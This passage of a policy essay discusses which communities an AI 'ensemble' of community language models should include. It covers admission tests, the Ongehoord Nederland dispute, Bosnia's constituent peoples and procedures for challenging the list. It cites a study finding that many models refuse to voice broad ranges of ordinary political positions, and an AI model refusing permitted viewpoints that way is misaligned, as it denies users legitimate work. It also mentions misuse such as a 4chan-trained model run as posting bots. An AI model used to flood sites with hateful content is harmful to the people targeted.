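- An activist trains a deliberately violent "Muslim" model to discredit Muslims. The rule catches this one, but the right response is to build a better model of Muslims, not to leave them out.

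An operator therefore also needs a test for the community and its views.

### Four admission tests

The simplest test is size. An operator could admit any group with at least, say, 1% of the adult population, much as the justified representation rule protects only groups of at least *n*/*k* people. Anyone with a good survey can check the result, and the operator doesn't have to judge anybody's opinions. But this test would exclude small, harmless groups such as the Samaritans and admit larger, harmful ones such as segregationists. The result also depends on where the operator draws borders, since a group below 1% of a country's population may be above 1% in one of its regions.

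A second option is for the operator to admit views within the Overton window, meaning those the public regards as acceptable, even if few people hold them. This protects small but familiar religions and keeps out views that would shock nearly everyone. But the test also favours whatever people already accept. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94% in 2021. An ensemble that applied this test in 1958 could have left out the approving view and, if widely used, might have slowed the change in opinion.

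Operators could instead require factual accuracy. This works for claims such as "vaccines cause autism", which research has shown to be false. However, many questions put to an ensemble are about values, such as whether a person should donate a kidney, and experiments can't answer those. Most communities also hold some false beliefs, so a strict requirement would exclude most of them. A racist group could still pass by quoting only accurate crime statistics. Accuracy is a better test for individual claims than for whole communities. The main model can keep a group's concern about medical consent and correct its mistake about vaccines.

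The remaining test is whether a view respects others' equal standing. It excludes views that call for violence against a group of people or for giving them fewer basic rights. In 1958, it would have excluded support for segregation and admitted support for interracial marriage, regardless of public opinion. Unlike the other three tests, it directly addresses what makes a group harmful. It is also the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what equal standing requires.

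### Rawls and Quong on reasonableness

The best-known defence of the equal-standing test comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asks how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality can share fair institutions. His answer relies on citizens being reasonable in two ways. They offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept that honest, intelligent people can reach different conclusions, because evidence is complex and people's experiences differ. They therefore don't use state power to impose their own religion or philosophy on everyone else.

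A reasonable doctrine, in this sense, can be unpopular, extreme or false. A Calvinist may believe that everyone outside the church is damned and still be reasonable, as long as they want unbelievers to have the same rights as believers. A doctrine that would take away other people's basic freedoms is unreasonable even if most of the population holds it. Rawls wrote that a society has to keep such doctrines in check, "like war and disease", so that they do not overturn justice.

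In *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that people who hold those doctrines keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship, but have no right to pursue unreasonable aims. He also argues that laws don't have to be justified in terms they accept. On this view, a racist is entitled to a fair trial and a vote, but has no valid objection that an equal-rights law fails to respect racism.

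Rawls and Quong were writing about laws, which people must obey. Nobody has to obey a chatbot's answer, so their argument can't settle what an ensemble should include. But it does show that an operator can count a person without treating that person's doctrine as a reasonable option, which helps explain why the right decision can differ between modes.

### Excluding opponents

The main objection is that whoever applies the test can use it to exclude their opponents. In the abortion debate, for example, either side could use it to exclude the other, because supporters of abortion rights say that bans deny women equal standing, and opponents say that abortion denies it to the unborn. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe has argued more generally that drawing the line between reasonable and unreasonable is a political decision, which liberals present as a moral one.

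The SGP, the orthodox Calvinist party in the Dutch parliament, is a difficult case. It barred women from standing as its candidates until 2013, after the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the state must act against the ban. A strict operator might have excluded the party for this reason, and an answer about euthanasia would then have lacked a religious argument unrelated to women in politics.

Operators can reduce this danger by applying the test to individual demands. The ensemble would then not have presented the SGP's position on female candidates as a reasonable option, but would have kept its position on euthanasia. Operators should also exclude a demand only if it openly calls for violence or for fewer rights for people whose status is not the subject of the dispute. Both sides of the abortion debate would then stay in, because they disagree about who has the rights in question.

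An operator can check whether its exclusions are consistent by swapping the groups. If it would exclude a demand to bar Muslims from public office, it should also exclude a demand to bar Christians. None of this makes the operator neutral, so outsiders need to see how it decided. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* accepts fixed categories if their scope is limited, the reasons are documented, known dissent is kept and affected people can seek a revision or appeal.

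### Ongehoord Nederland and the Dutch broadcasting system

Dutch public broadcasting uses a size threshold to admit groups. Much of its airtime goes to associations that represent different parts of society. A new association needs at least 50,000 paying members, about 0.3% of the population, and must offer something that existing broadcasters do not. The threshold measures commitment as well as support, because people have to join and pay.

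In 2021 the government gave provisional recognition to two new broadcasters that had passed the same size test but had very different audiences. Omroep Zwart wanted more room for ethnic minorities and other people it considered underrepresented. Ongehoord Nederland ("Unheard Netherlands") appealed to people who felt that established media ignored their views on subjects such as immigration.

Disputes began soon after Ongehoord Nederland went on air in 2022. Gunay Uslu, then the state secretary responsible for the media, replied to MPs' questions about an episode in which the Flemish politician Filip Dewinter promoted the "replacement" theory (Uslu, 2022, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). According to this conspiracy theory, elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants.

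In April 2023 NPO, the organisation that runs the public networks, asked the government to withdraw the broadcaster's recognition for failing to cooperate with other public broadcasters. The state secretary told the lower house in a letter that the government planned to refuse (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2023). The law required a structural and very manifest lack of cooperation, and the state secretary did not think the evidence showed one.

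The second attempt followed a July 2026 broadcast in which presenters approved of some of Adolf Hitler's remarks. The media regulator called the programme a turning point and said it no longer trusted the broadcaster to operate properly, according to DutchNews' *Minister given permission to axe far-right TV broadcaster* (2026). NPO then made a new request to revoke the broadcaster's licence, but insisted that the Hitler item was not the reason and that judging programme content was not its job, as Dagblad010's *NPO verzoekt minister licentie Ongehoord Nederland in te trekken* (2026) reports.

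On 8 September 2026 Rianne Letschert, the minister responsible for the media, began the procedure to withdraw recognition. The ministry's press release, in Cultuurpers' *Minister plans to withdraw recognition of Ongehoord Nederland* (2026), gives three grounds:

- The regulator found systematic failures to follow the rules, spend public money lawfully and meet journalistic standards.
- NPO found a manifest and systematic lack of cooperation, partly because of repeated breaches of the journalistic code.
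- The regulator had imposed two sanctions within a year, one over a conflict of interest and the editorial charter, and the other over incomplete financial records.

Letschert said the decision had "nothing to do with the views or the people that organisation represents". Several right-wing politicians doubted this in a parliamentary debate that month, according to Dagblad010's *Rechtse partijen sceptisch over intrekken licentie ON!* (2026). Caroline van der Plas of the Farmer-Citizen Movement suspected that people had done everything they could to get the broadcaster off the air. Others replied that the legal grounds existed before the Hitler item, and that other broadcasters had changed their behaviour after criticism.

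The broadcaster still has its recognition. On 11 November, after a meeting at the ministry, its director said there was still no date for a final decision (Nieuws.nl, *Besluit over vergunning ON! nog zonder datum*, 2026). A media lawyer quoted in Dagblad010's *Advocaat* (2026) expects that objections and court cases could take years after that decision.

Rules about conduct have an advantage over rules about opinions, because a court can check whether an organisation kept proper accounts. But enforcement still arouses suspicion when it follows a notorious broadcast, especially one that the regulator called a turning point. Conduct rules also don't settle what happens to the audience. Even in the debate about withdrawal, MPs asked how the broadcaster's point of view would return to the public networks, because they thought it made the networks more diverse.

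An ensemble's operator can judge an organisation's conduct separately from the views of the community it represents. If the organisation supplies forged texts or refuses an audit, the operator can reject its model and build another for the same community from a better source. The operator should use a separate test to decide whether the community's views belong in the ensemble.

### The case for inclusion and the case for exclusion

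The most basic reason to include harmful groups is accuracy. A system that omits a hostile movement gives a false picture of society, and the movement's targets may most need an accurate picture. For instance, a Jewish organisation deciding how much to spend on security needs to know how common antisemitism is.

Harmful views are also easier to oppose if people understand them. Teachers, moderators and relatives of people drawn into extremist groups may need to know which arguments those groups use and why they attract followers. A main model whose only information about an extremist group comes from its critics could describe the group too crudely to help. Finally, operators may exclude a view that turns out to be right, as the polls on interracial marriage suggest.

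The first reason to exclude fringe and harmful groups is that including them legitimizes their views. An answer that lists a demand to disenfranchise Muslims between two tax proposals presents that demand as another respectable option, even without recommending it. Muslim readers then have to read a calm debate about whether they should have rights.

The replacement theory also carries a risk of violence. The Dutch government confirmed to the Tweede Kamer (2023) that it knew of a link between the theory and a movement that considers terrorism a legitimate way to create a white state. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 named his manifesto after the theory. Such cases are a good reason not to produce persuasive versions of the theory on request, though they don't show that a chatbot's summary would cause an attack.

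Misuse is a more immediate concern, because a community model can be used without the ensemble. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on posts from 4chan's politics board and used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages there. Feng and colleagues' method similarly fine-tunes a small open model on a community's texts. Anyone who obtained a faithful model of a hateful forum could use it to flood other sites with similar posts.

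The arguments for including harmful groups are strong, but they mostly support describing those groups, while the arguments for exclusion apply mainly to systems that speak for them. Researchers can use surveys to measure how many people hold a view, and can explain its appeal, without a model that argues for it fluently.

### Different answers for different modes

A distributional answer has to count everyone in the reference population. Suppose 88% of a country's adults think people of every religion should be allowed to hold public office, and 12% do not. If the operator drops the groups that disagree and rescales the rest, the system reports 100% support. That figure would be false, and it would hide from religious minorities the hostility that threatens them.

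An operator can count a harmful group by entering its survey answers directly into the weighted average, instead of asking a community model to comment in the group's voice. This gives the right percentage without adding a source of propaganda to the system.

The Overton mode needs a stricter rule because it presents views as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues' definition is not enough, because 12% might well count as a significant part of the population. An operator who wants to exclude demands for unequal rights has to add that condition openly. The answer can still mention, when relevant, that a minority rejects equal access to office, as long as it does not present that position as reasonable.

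Small and harmless groups with a reason that nobody else has raised should have the easiest entry to this mode.

The steerable mode carries the most risk because it presents one community's view without comments from others to challenge it. A user who asks for a white nationalist's opinion of immigration could receive ready-made propaganda. For harmful groups, the operator can instead provide a third-person description that covers the group's main claims, why people join and the evidence against those claims. The operator could also give approved researchers access, on a separate system, to a model that represents the group's views more faithfully.

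Removing a harmful group's model can make things worse, because the system falls back on the closest available group. A request for a neo-Nazi view might go to the model of conservative news readers, and the answer would present ordinary conservatives as neo-Nazis. An operator that excludes a group from steering therefore has to let the main model refuse or say that it has no suitable community.

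### Views that the main model will not voice

The main model writes the final answer, and it may refuse to express a view even if the operator has admitted it to the pool. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measured the range of political positions that different models would express.

The researchers used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on a map with an economic scale and a libertarian-authoritarian one. They had each model write a short essay on each statement instead of asking whether it agreed, first without a role and then in eight extreme roles, such as an authoritarian on the economic left. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated each essay's position. The researchers also judged 248 essays themselves, and its ratings of agreement or disagreement matched theirs 90.3% of the time. The positions a model reached formed its Overton window, which the researchers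 measured as a share of the whole map.

Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, left-wing or right-wing, or for positions that combined free markets with social liberalism. Most could express strongly left-wing and liberal views, which were also closest to their usual position. Among the 27 models with listed results, the range of positions a model would express covered between 0.3% of the map (Claude 2.1) and 67.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash), and only eight models covered more than half.

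The range of political views these models will express doesn't match any sensible test of harm. Someone who wants low taxes and legal cannabis is economically right-wing and socially liberal, and threatens nobody's equal standing. Some authoritarian views are dangerous, but the Political Compass also counts support for the death penalty as authoritarian, a view that about half of Americans hold. An operator who used a model's refusals as a safety filter would exclude legitimate views along with harmful ones.

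The windows also change between versions of a model. The window for Meta's Llama 2 covered 1.7% of the map, compared with 14.8% for Llama 3 and 50.6% for Llama 4. An operator that upgraded its main model could therefore change which views reach users, even if its list of communities stayed the same.

The study can't distinguish a model that refuses to express a position from one that plays the role badly. The researchers also sampled each answer only once and did not report which statements caused the difficulty. Nearly all the models are now old, so the figures may not describe current ones. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi stress that the windows describe what models express and don't show which ideas deserve a hearing.

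The size of the problem is unknown for a community ensemble. Feng and colleagues tried their ensemble with the smallest Llama 2 model, which had the 1.7% window, but focused on a larger Llama 2 model and ChatGPT. A model with a narrow window might express more when it has a community's comment to work from. Feng and colleagues' check for bias against left, centre or right comments did not cover communities with more extreme views. Before admitting such a group, an operator should give the main model the group's comments and check whether it reports, softens or omits them.

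### Three hypothetical applicants

An ensemble serves a country with 10 million adults and receives three applications. The first comes from a religious community of 4,000 adults who neither give nor accept organs because they believe a body must be buried whole. They don't ask others to follow this rule. The second comes from a movement with 900,000 supporters that wants to take the vote away from Muslims. It rejects violence and is careful with its facts. The third comes from an online group of 30,000 people who believe mobile phone masts cause cancer and want them removed.

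| Test | Burial community | Movement against Muslim voting | Phone mast group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (at least 1%) | Fails, at 0.04% | Passes, at 9% | Fails, at 0.3% |
| Public acceptability | Probably passes | Depends on the public | Probably passes |
| Factual accuracy | Passes, since the belief is religious | Passes | Fails |
| Equal standing | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Only the movement that wants to take away other people's rights passes the size test. It would also be the only group to meet the Dutch threshold of 50,000 members if all the supporters joined.

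The operator should admit the burial community to the Overton and steerable modes. Its belief could add a religious consideration to an answer about kidney donation, and a member may want advice that respects that belief. The community is too small for an ordinary survey to measure separately, but its members still count as part of the population in the distributional mode.

Any distribution of opinion about voting rights should include the movement's supporters. An Overton answer should not present their demand as a reasonable option, and the steerable mode should describe the movement but not write speeches for it. If its supporters have distinctive views on farm subsidies, the operator can include those views as it would anyone else's.

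Correcting the phone mast group's health claim matters more than excluding the group. An Overton answer about a new mast can include the group's demand that residents have a say in where it goes, and should state that research has not shown that masts cause cancer. A user can ask for the group's view in the steerable mode, but the system should attribute the health claim to the group and correct it. The operator should not let the group's model answer someone who has cancer and wants medical advice.

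## Making the list open to challenge

The operator in that example ruled on three applications without asking any of the applicants whether the finished models represented them. Members of the burial community could object to a company using software to speak for them, even if the model predicted their answers very well. A company needs different evidence to show that it has the right to speak for people through a model than to show that the model is accurate.

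### Representation as a claim

*The Representative Claim*, by the political theorist Michael Saward (2006), treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others can reject. Elections are only one setting for such claims. In Saward's scheme, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which relates to a referent. In an ensemble, the operator is the maker and the community model is the subject. The object is the picture of the community that the model's answers convey, the referent is the actual people, and the audience is whoever reads the answers.

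Saward separates the object from the referent because any portrayal of a group selects some features and leaves out others. Members of the group can dispute the portrayal and question the maker's right to say what they want. An ensemble makes such disputes less likely, because its audience is mostly outsiders. If a politician misdescribes a town in a speech, residents will probably object, but a hospital's ensemble could misdescribe the burial community to surgeons for years without any member finding out. Saward also warns that claims can silence the people they describe, especially when a small elite controls the technology for making those claims.

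In *Making Representations*, a later summary of his theory, Saward argues that a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under suitable conditions. Outside observers can study those conditions but can't accept the claim on the constituency's behalf, so an operator can't certify its own models. Townsend and Lupin describe how a person can become a group's spokesperson by taking on the role without anyone objecting. An operator can't rely on silence in the same way, because people can't object to a model they have never heard of.

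Saward's critics ask how anyone could tell a legitimate claim from a preposterous one if claims help to create the groups they describe. The commentary *Making representations* asks what role is left for the real people behind the portrayal. Operators have a partial answer, because they can compare a model's output with members' own answers. The claim that a model was "trained on posts from this forum" needs only an honest record of the data, while the claim that it "answers as members do" needs survey evidence. The claim that it "speaks for this community" also needs members to have seen the model's answers, accepted it in that role and kept the power to withdraw their acceptance.

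### Alcoff on speaking for others

The philosopher Linda Alcoff, in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person as Native women. At a Montreal book fair in 1988, Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over", and Alcoff reports that Cameron agreed. The writers said her books disempowered Native authors, which could be true even if the books were accurate.

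A community model could displace people in the same way. A hospital ethics committee that can consult a model at any hour and at almost no cost may stop calling members of the community.

Alcoff accepts that people should sometimes speak for others, since speaking only for oneself can be a way of avoiding responsibility when others need support. She proposes that speakers examine their impulse to speak, their position, their accountability and the effects of their words. An operator can ask whether anyone needs a model of a community when its members are available to answer, and who will correct the model's mistakes. To measure one effect, the operator can check whether organisations consult real members less often after they start using the ensemble.

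Changing "speaks for" to "describes" solves only part of the problem. Alcoff argues that speaking about people also helps shape how others see them, so descriptions need checking too. Disclaimers don't always work either. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom audiences take for spokespersons despite their repeated denials. In the Stanford interview *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom others treat as speaking for all Black people. Users are likely to treat the only Muslim model in a pool the same way, whatever its label.

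### Leaders and internal minorities

A community's leaders are the easiest people to ask for approval, because an operator can find them and they can sign an agreement. But minorities within the community may reject the model their leaders approved, and leaders may also control who counts as a member.

The US Supreme Court faced such a dispute in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). The Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children had grown up there, challenged the rule. The Court held that the tribe was immune from such lawsuits in federal court, which left the decision with the tribe. There are good reasons to let a tribe decide its own membership, but an operator that used the official roll to find reviewers would exclude people like the Martinez children, who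 have an obvious interest in how a model describes the Pueblo's customs.

Leaving a community may protect a dissenter from its rules, but strangers will still get the model's account of what people from that community believe. Defenders of group autonomy often reply that dissenters can leave, but that does not solve this problem.

Majority acceptance can hide the same problem. Suppose 70 men and 30 women review a model of their religious community, and 90% of the men but only 20% of the women accept it. Overall acceptance is 69%. Even with equal numbers of men and women, it would be 55%, still a majority. An operator should therefore report acceptance separately for the main subgroups, much as CIP's platform requires support in every opinion group.

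If each subgroup had a veto, a small faction could block a model that nearly everyone else wanted. A better response to serious dissent is to change the model's answers or its description. In this example, the operator could add to the answers that many women disagree, or present the model as one of the community's official teaching.

### Consent and the right to refuse

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people whose online writing is used to train language models never agreed to that use and don't know about it. A community model goes further by using their writing to represent the views of people like them.

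Individual consent would not be enough, because groups can have interests of their own. Starting in 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, believing it would be used to study diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples. The tribe as a whole would have had a stake in the migration study even if every donor had consented to it.

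Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put this approach into practice when it collected hundreds of hours of Māori speech, built its own speech recognition software and kept control of the recordings.

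Authority to control data includes the right to refuse a model altogether, even an accurate one. A people may want to protect ceremonial knowledge, or may fear that officials will consult the model instead of them. Canadian governments, for example, have a legal duty to consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that could affect their rights, and consulting a chatbot can't fulfil that duty.

A tribal government can refuse a model on behalf of its people, although some members may disagree. Deaf people, atheists and Muslims have no body with that authority. Letting one association refuse for all Deaf people would override those who wanted a model, but if nobody could refuse, the operator could ignore every objection.

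Operators can reduce this difficulty by treating different refusals separately:

- Any person can withdraw their own texts. Retraining is practical here because community models are small.
- A recognised governing body can refuse the use of its name and of knowledge that the community holds collectively.
- Where no such body exists, the operator can ask a sample of members whether they want a model at all, and should not build one if most say no.

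None of these refusals requires the operator to remove people from a distributional answer if they agreed to take part in a survey. In the steerable mode, the operator should tell users that the community has declined to have a model, instead of using the nearest group's model.

### Plural outputs and plural procedures

Rashid Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*. Outcome pluralism concerns a system's answers and covers the Overton, steerable and distributional modes. Procedural pluralism requires affected people to have power over the categories, the evidence, how the system combines judgments, and later revisions. An ensemble could do well in all three modes even if nobody outside the company can change its list of communities.

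Mushkani uses the term "procedural standing" for people's power to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system, instead of only supplying it with data. In one of the paper's cases, residents helped to train a model that generates images of public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Majority voting then turned their judgments into pairs of preferred and rejected images. People favoured the trained model's images over the original's, but many comparisons remained neutral. A neutral answer can mean that one image is safer but less comfortable than the other, which a preferred-or-rejected label can't record.

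Mushkani proposes an audit called Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance. Auditors record each of five dimensions as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown, and give no numerical score. The table shows how the dimensions apply to a community ensemble.

| Dimension | What the auditor asks | Evidence an operator could show |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can affected people contest the categories? | A log of disputed groups and the replies |
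| Epistemic inclusion | Which kinds of knowledge count? | Paid interviews with members as well as collected texts |
| Procedural authority | Do participants have power or only a voice? | A right to pause a model or appeal to a named person |
| Evaluation pluralism | Do the results preserve disagreement? | Acceptance figures for each subgroup, including people who abstained |
| Lifecycle accountability | Who is responsible after release? | Review dates and conditions for withdrawing a model |

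Auditors should not treat a published list of communities as evidence of procedural authority, because it shows what the operator chose but not that anyone else could change it. A workshop counts as authority only if the operator had to follow its conclusions or respond to them. Based on its published description, Feng and colleagues' ensemble would probably receive "absent" for procedural authority, since no community has a right to demand a model.

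The audit is an untested checklist. Mushkani developed it from existing literature, 11 expert interviews and three urban projects, all described in papers that Mushkani wrote or co-wrote. Mushkani says nobody has shown that different auditors would reach the same verdicts, or that audits improve how organisations govern AI.

The levels of democratic control proposed by Ovadya and colleagues measure only how much power the public has over a decision. A company can use different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts but only advises on general policy.

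A higher level is not always better. The Oversight Board was not designed to represent the public, and Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding a company to the results of a process with unrepresentative or badly informed participants. They think the case for giving up control is strongest when a decision substantially affects outsiders who can't easily avoid its effects. An ensemble that advises judges fits that description much better than one that recommends films.

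### Bosnia's three constituent peoples

Bosnia and Herzegovina wrote a list of groups into its constitution and has been unable to revise the list. The constitution, part of the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, names three "constituent peoples": Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Each has five of the 15 seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament, and one of the three seats in the Presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. The rule also excluded members of the country's other national minorities, which number 14 according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*.

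The constitution contained no test of ethnicity, so people belonged to whichever group they declared. Sejdić and Finci could have qualified by declaring themselves Croats, but did not want to. The Serb member of the Presidency also had to come from Republika Srpska, one of the country's two main regions, and the other two members from the Federation, so a Serb living in the Federation could not stand.

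In *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the arrangement had a serious purpose. The war had involved genocide, and peace needed the approval of all three peoples. The Court thought this could explain why Roma and Jewish communities were missing from the negotiations, "without necessarily justifying" it. By 2009, however, the country was more stable and had promised to change its election rules. There were also ways to share power without excluding everyone else. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts, had suggested that no more than one member of the Presidency should come from any one people or from the "others". The Court found that the rules for both offices discriminated unlawfully.

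The ruling did not break the deadlock over constitutional reform, although observers had hoped it would, as GLOBALCIT's *European Court of Human Rights rules against Bosnia and Herzegovina* reported. The Court later ruled for Azra Zornić, who refused to declare any ethnicity, and for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak from Republika Srpska. Yet the Presidency that took office on 16 November 2026, almost 17 years after the first judgment, again consists of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, according to Sarajevo Times' *The new Presidency of Bosnia and Herzegovina began its Mandate* (2026). A working group on reform had two proposals in October but had missed its February deadline, according to Faktor's *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao*. The group said it had failed to meet because of the summer, holidays and the election campaign.

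The amendment procedure helps explain the delay. Both chambers of parliament must approve a change, so the excluded citizens need the consent of the House of Peoples, where only members of the three named peoples can sit.

Groups already on the list have also used the reform to pursue their own complaints. Dnevni avaz's *Od presude "Sejdić-Finci" stigli do "legitimnog predstavljanja"* (2026) argues that the HDZ, the main Bosnian Croat party, outplayed its rivals and turned a debate about the judgment into one about "legitimate representation". The HDZ objects that any voter in the Federation can vote for the Croat seat. Željko Komšić won it four times, and the party says Bosniak votes elected him. This is a reasonable concern about who may choose a group's representative, but settling it would not let a Roma or Jewish citizen stand for the seat.

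The case shows the danger of letting the groups on a list control who can join it, though it is not a legal precedent for AI, because nobody loses the right to hold office when an ensemble has no model of their community. The Venice Commission also observed that separate ethnic seats encourage people to vote for the strongest advocate of their own group. An ensemble could similarly encourage organisers to exaggerate their communities' differences if communities had to prove they were distinctive to get a model.

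### Race and ethnicity categories in the United States

The US government has had more success in revising a list. Its Office of Management and Budget sets the minimum race and ethnicity categories for federal data in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. In March 2024 it made the first major changes since 1997. It combined the separate questions about race and Hispanic ethnicity into one, and added a Middle Eastern or North African category for people it had classified as White.

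The office had published draft proposals in January 2023 and received more than 20,000 comments. It explained its final decisions and created a committee to review the categories every ten years. Even so, the new category took decades of campaigning. The Census Bureau tested such a category in 2015 with good results but left it out of the 2020 census.

The change may not last. In September 2025 the Trump administration gave agencies six more months to comply, which moved the final deadline to September 2029. By December 2025 officials were reviewing the new categories. The public could comment, but the same office still controlled the outcome.

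The number of comments is also a poor measure of public support, because well-organised groups can submit more of them. Some people with a stake in the result remained dissatisfied, including Afro-Latino advocates, who feared that a combined question would lead some people to report being Hispanic but not Black.

### A procedure for ensembles

A procedure for challenging an ensemble's list of communities needs an independent body to decide challenges and an effective way to change the list. Bosnia's excluded citizens had an independent court but lacked the second. Americans could comment on a draft, but no independent body decided the outcome.

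The operator should begin by publishing the list with its reasons. Each entry should give the sources of the texts, the checks on accuracy, who approved the model and what the operator claims for it. The operator should also list the groups it rejected. Publishing all this mainly takes staff time, but it can endanger people, such as gay men in a country that imprisons them, so an independent reviewer may need to see some details in private. Organised groups can also study the published reasons and write applications that repeat what worked before.

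Members should then review the model's answers. The operator should ask them, as separate questions, whether the answers are accurate and whether they accept the model as speaking for them. Paying 200 people $25 an hour for two hours each would cost $10,000 per community, or $200,000 for a list of 20, before recruitment costs.

Selecting reviewers at random makes it harder for an organised group to take over this review. In a community of 100,000, a campaign with 200 supporters could dominate an open online poll, but a random sample of 200 members would on average include fewer than one of those supporters. Many communities have no membership register to sample from. If the operator borrows an association's mailing list, the association has in effect chosen the reviewers. Recruiting through several unconnected organisations reduces this risk, but it still misses people who belong to none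 of them.

Groups without a model need a way to apply for one. Applicants should show a few questions on which the current models misrepresent them or miss their reasons. A petition would be cheap to run, but a threshold of 10,000 signatures would shut out the burial community, which has only 4,000 adults. Assessing applications takes skilled work, and a campaign can now use AI to write thousands of them. The operator can combine applications that make the same point and assess them once. It should also pay for small groups to get help with their applications, since professional lobbyists will otherwise write the best ones.

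The list also needs a revision date. If each entry expires after, say, two years unless the operator renews it, the groups already included can't keep their places by blocking change. The operator should correct serious errors sooner. Frequent renewal means repeating the member reviews. It also makes answers harder to compare over time, so the operator should keep numbered versions of the list. Campaigners will concentrate their efforts just before each deadline, while groups with no paid staff may miss it. The operator can limit the campaigners' advantage by announcing the dates early and accepting evidence all year.

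Someone other than the operator should decide appeals. A panel could include people chosen by lot as well as specialists in surveys and minority rights. Its members need pay, staff and access to the models, which makes the panel one of the most expensive parts of the procedure. If the operator can dismiss members or cut their budget, it controls the panel. If the listed communities appoint them, those communities can keep rivals out, as Bosnia's constituent peoples can. Fixed terms, funding paid in advance and a ban on members hearing cases about their own organisations would help keep the panel independent.

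The panel's decisions should be binding and have an automatic consequence, or the operator can delay for years, as Bosnia's politicians have. For example, a rule could require an operator that loses an appeal to correct the model within 60 days, or else remove it from the steerable mode and stop claiming that it speaks for the community. The community's survey answers would still count in the distributional mode.

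A small developer can't afford the full procedure for a chatbot that recommends films, and probably doesn't need it. It can publish its list of communities, name someone who must answer complaints, and avoid claiming that its models represent anyone. A hospital or court that uses an ensemble should pay for the full procedure.
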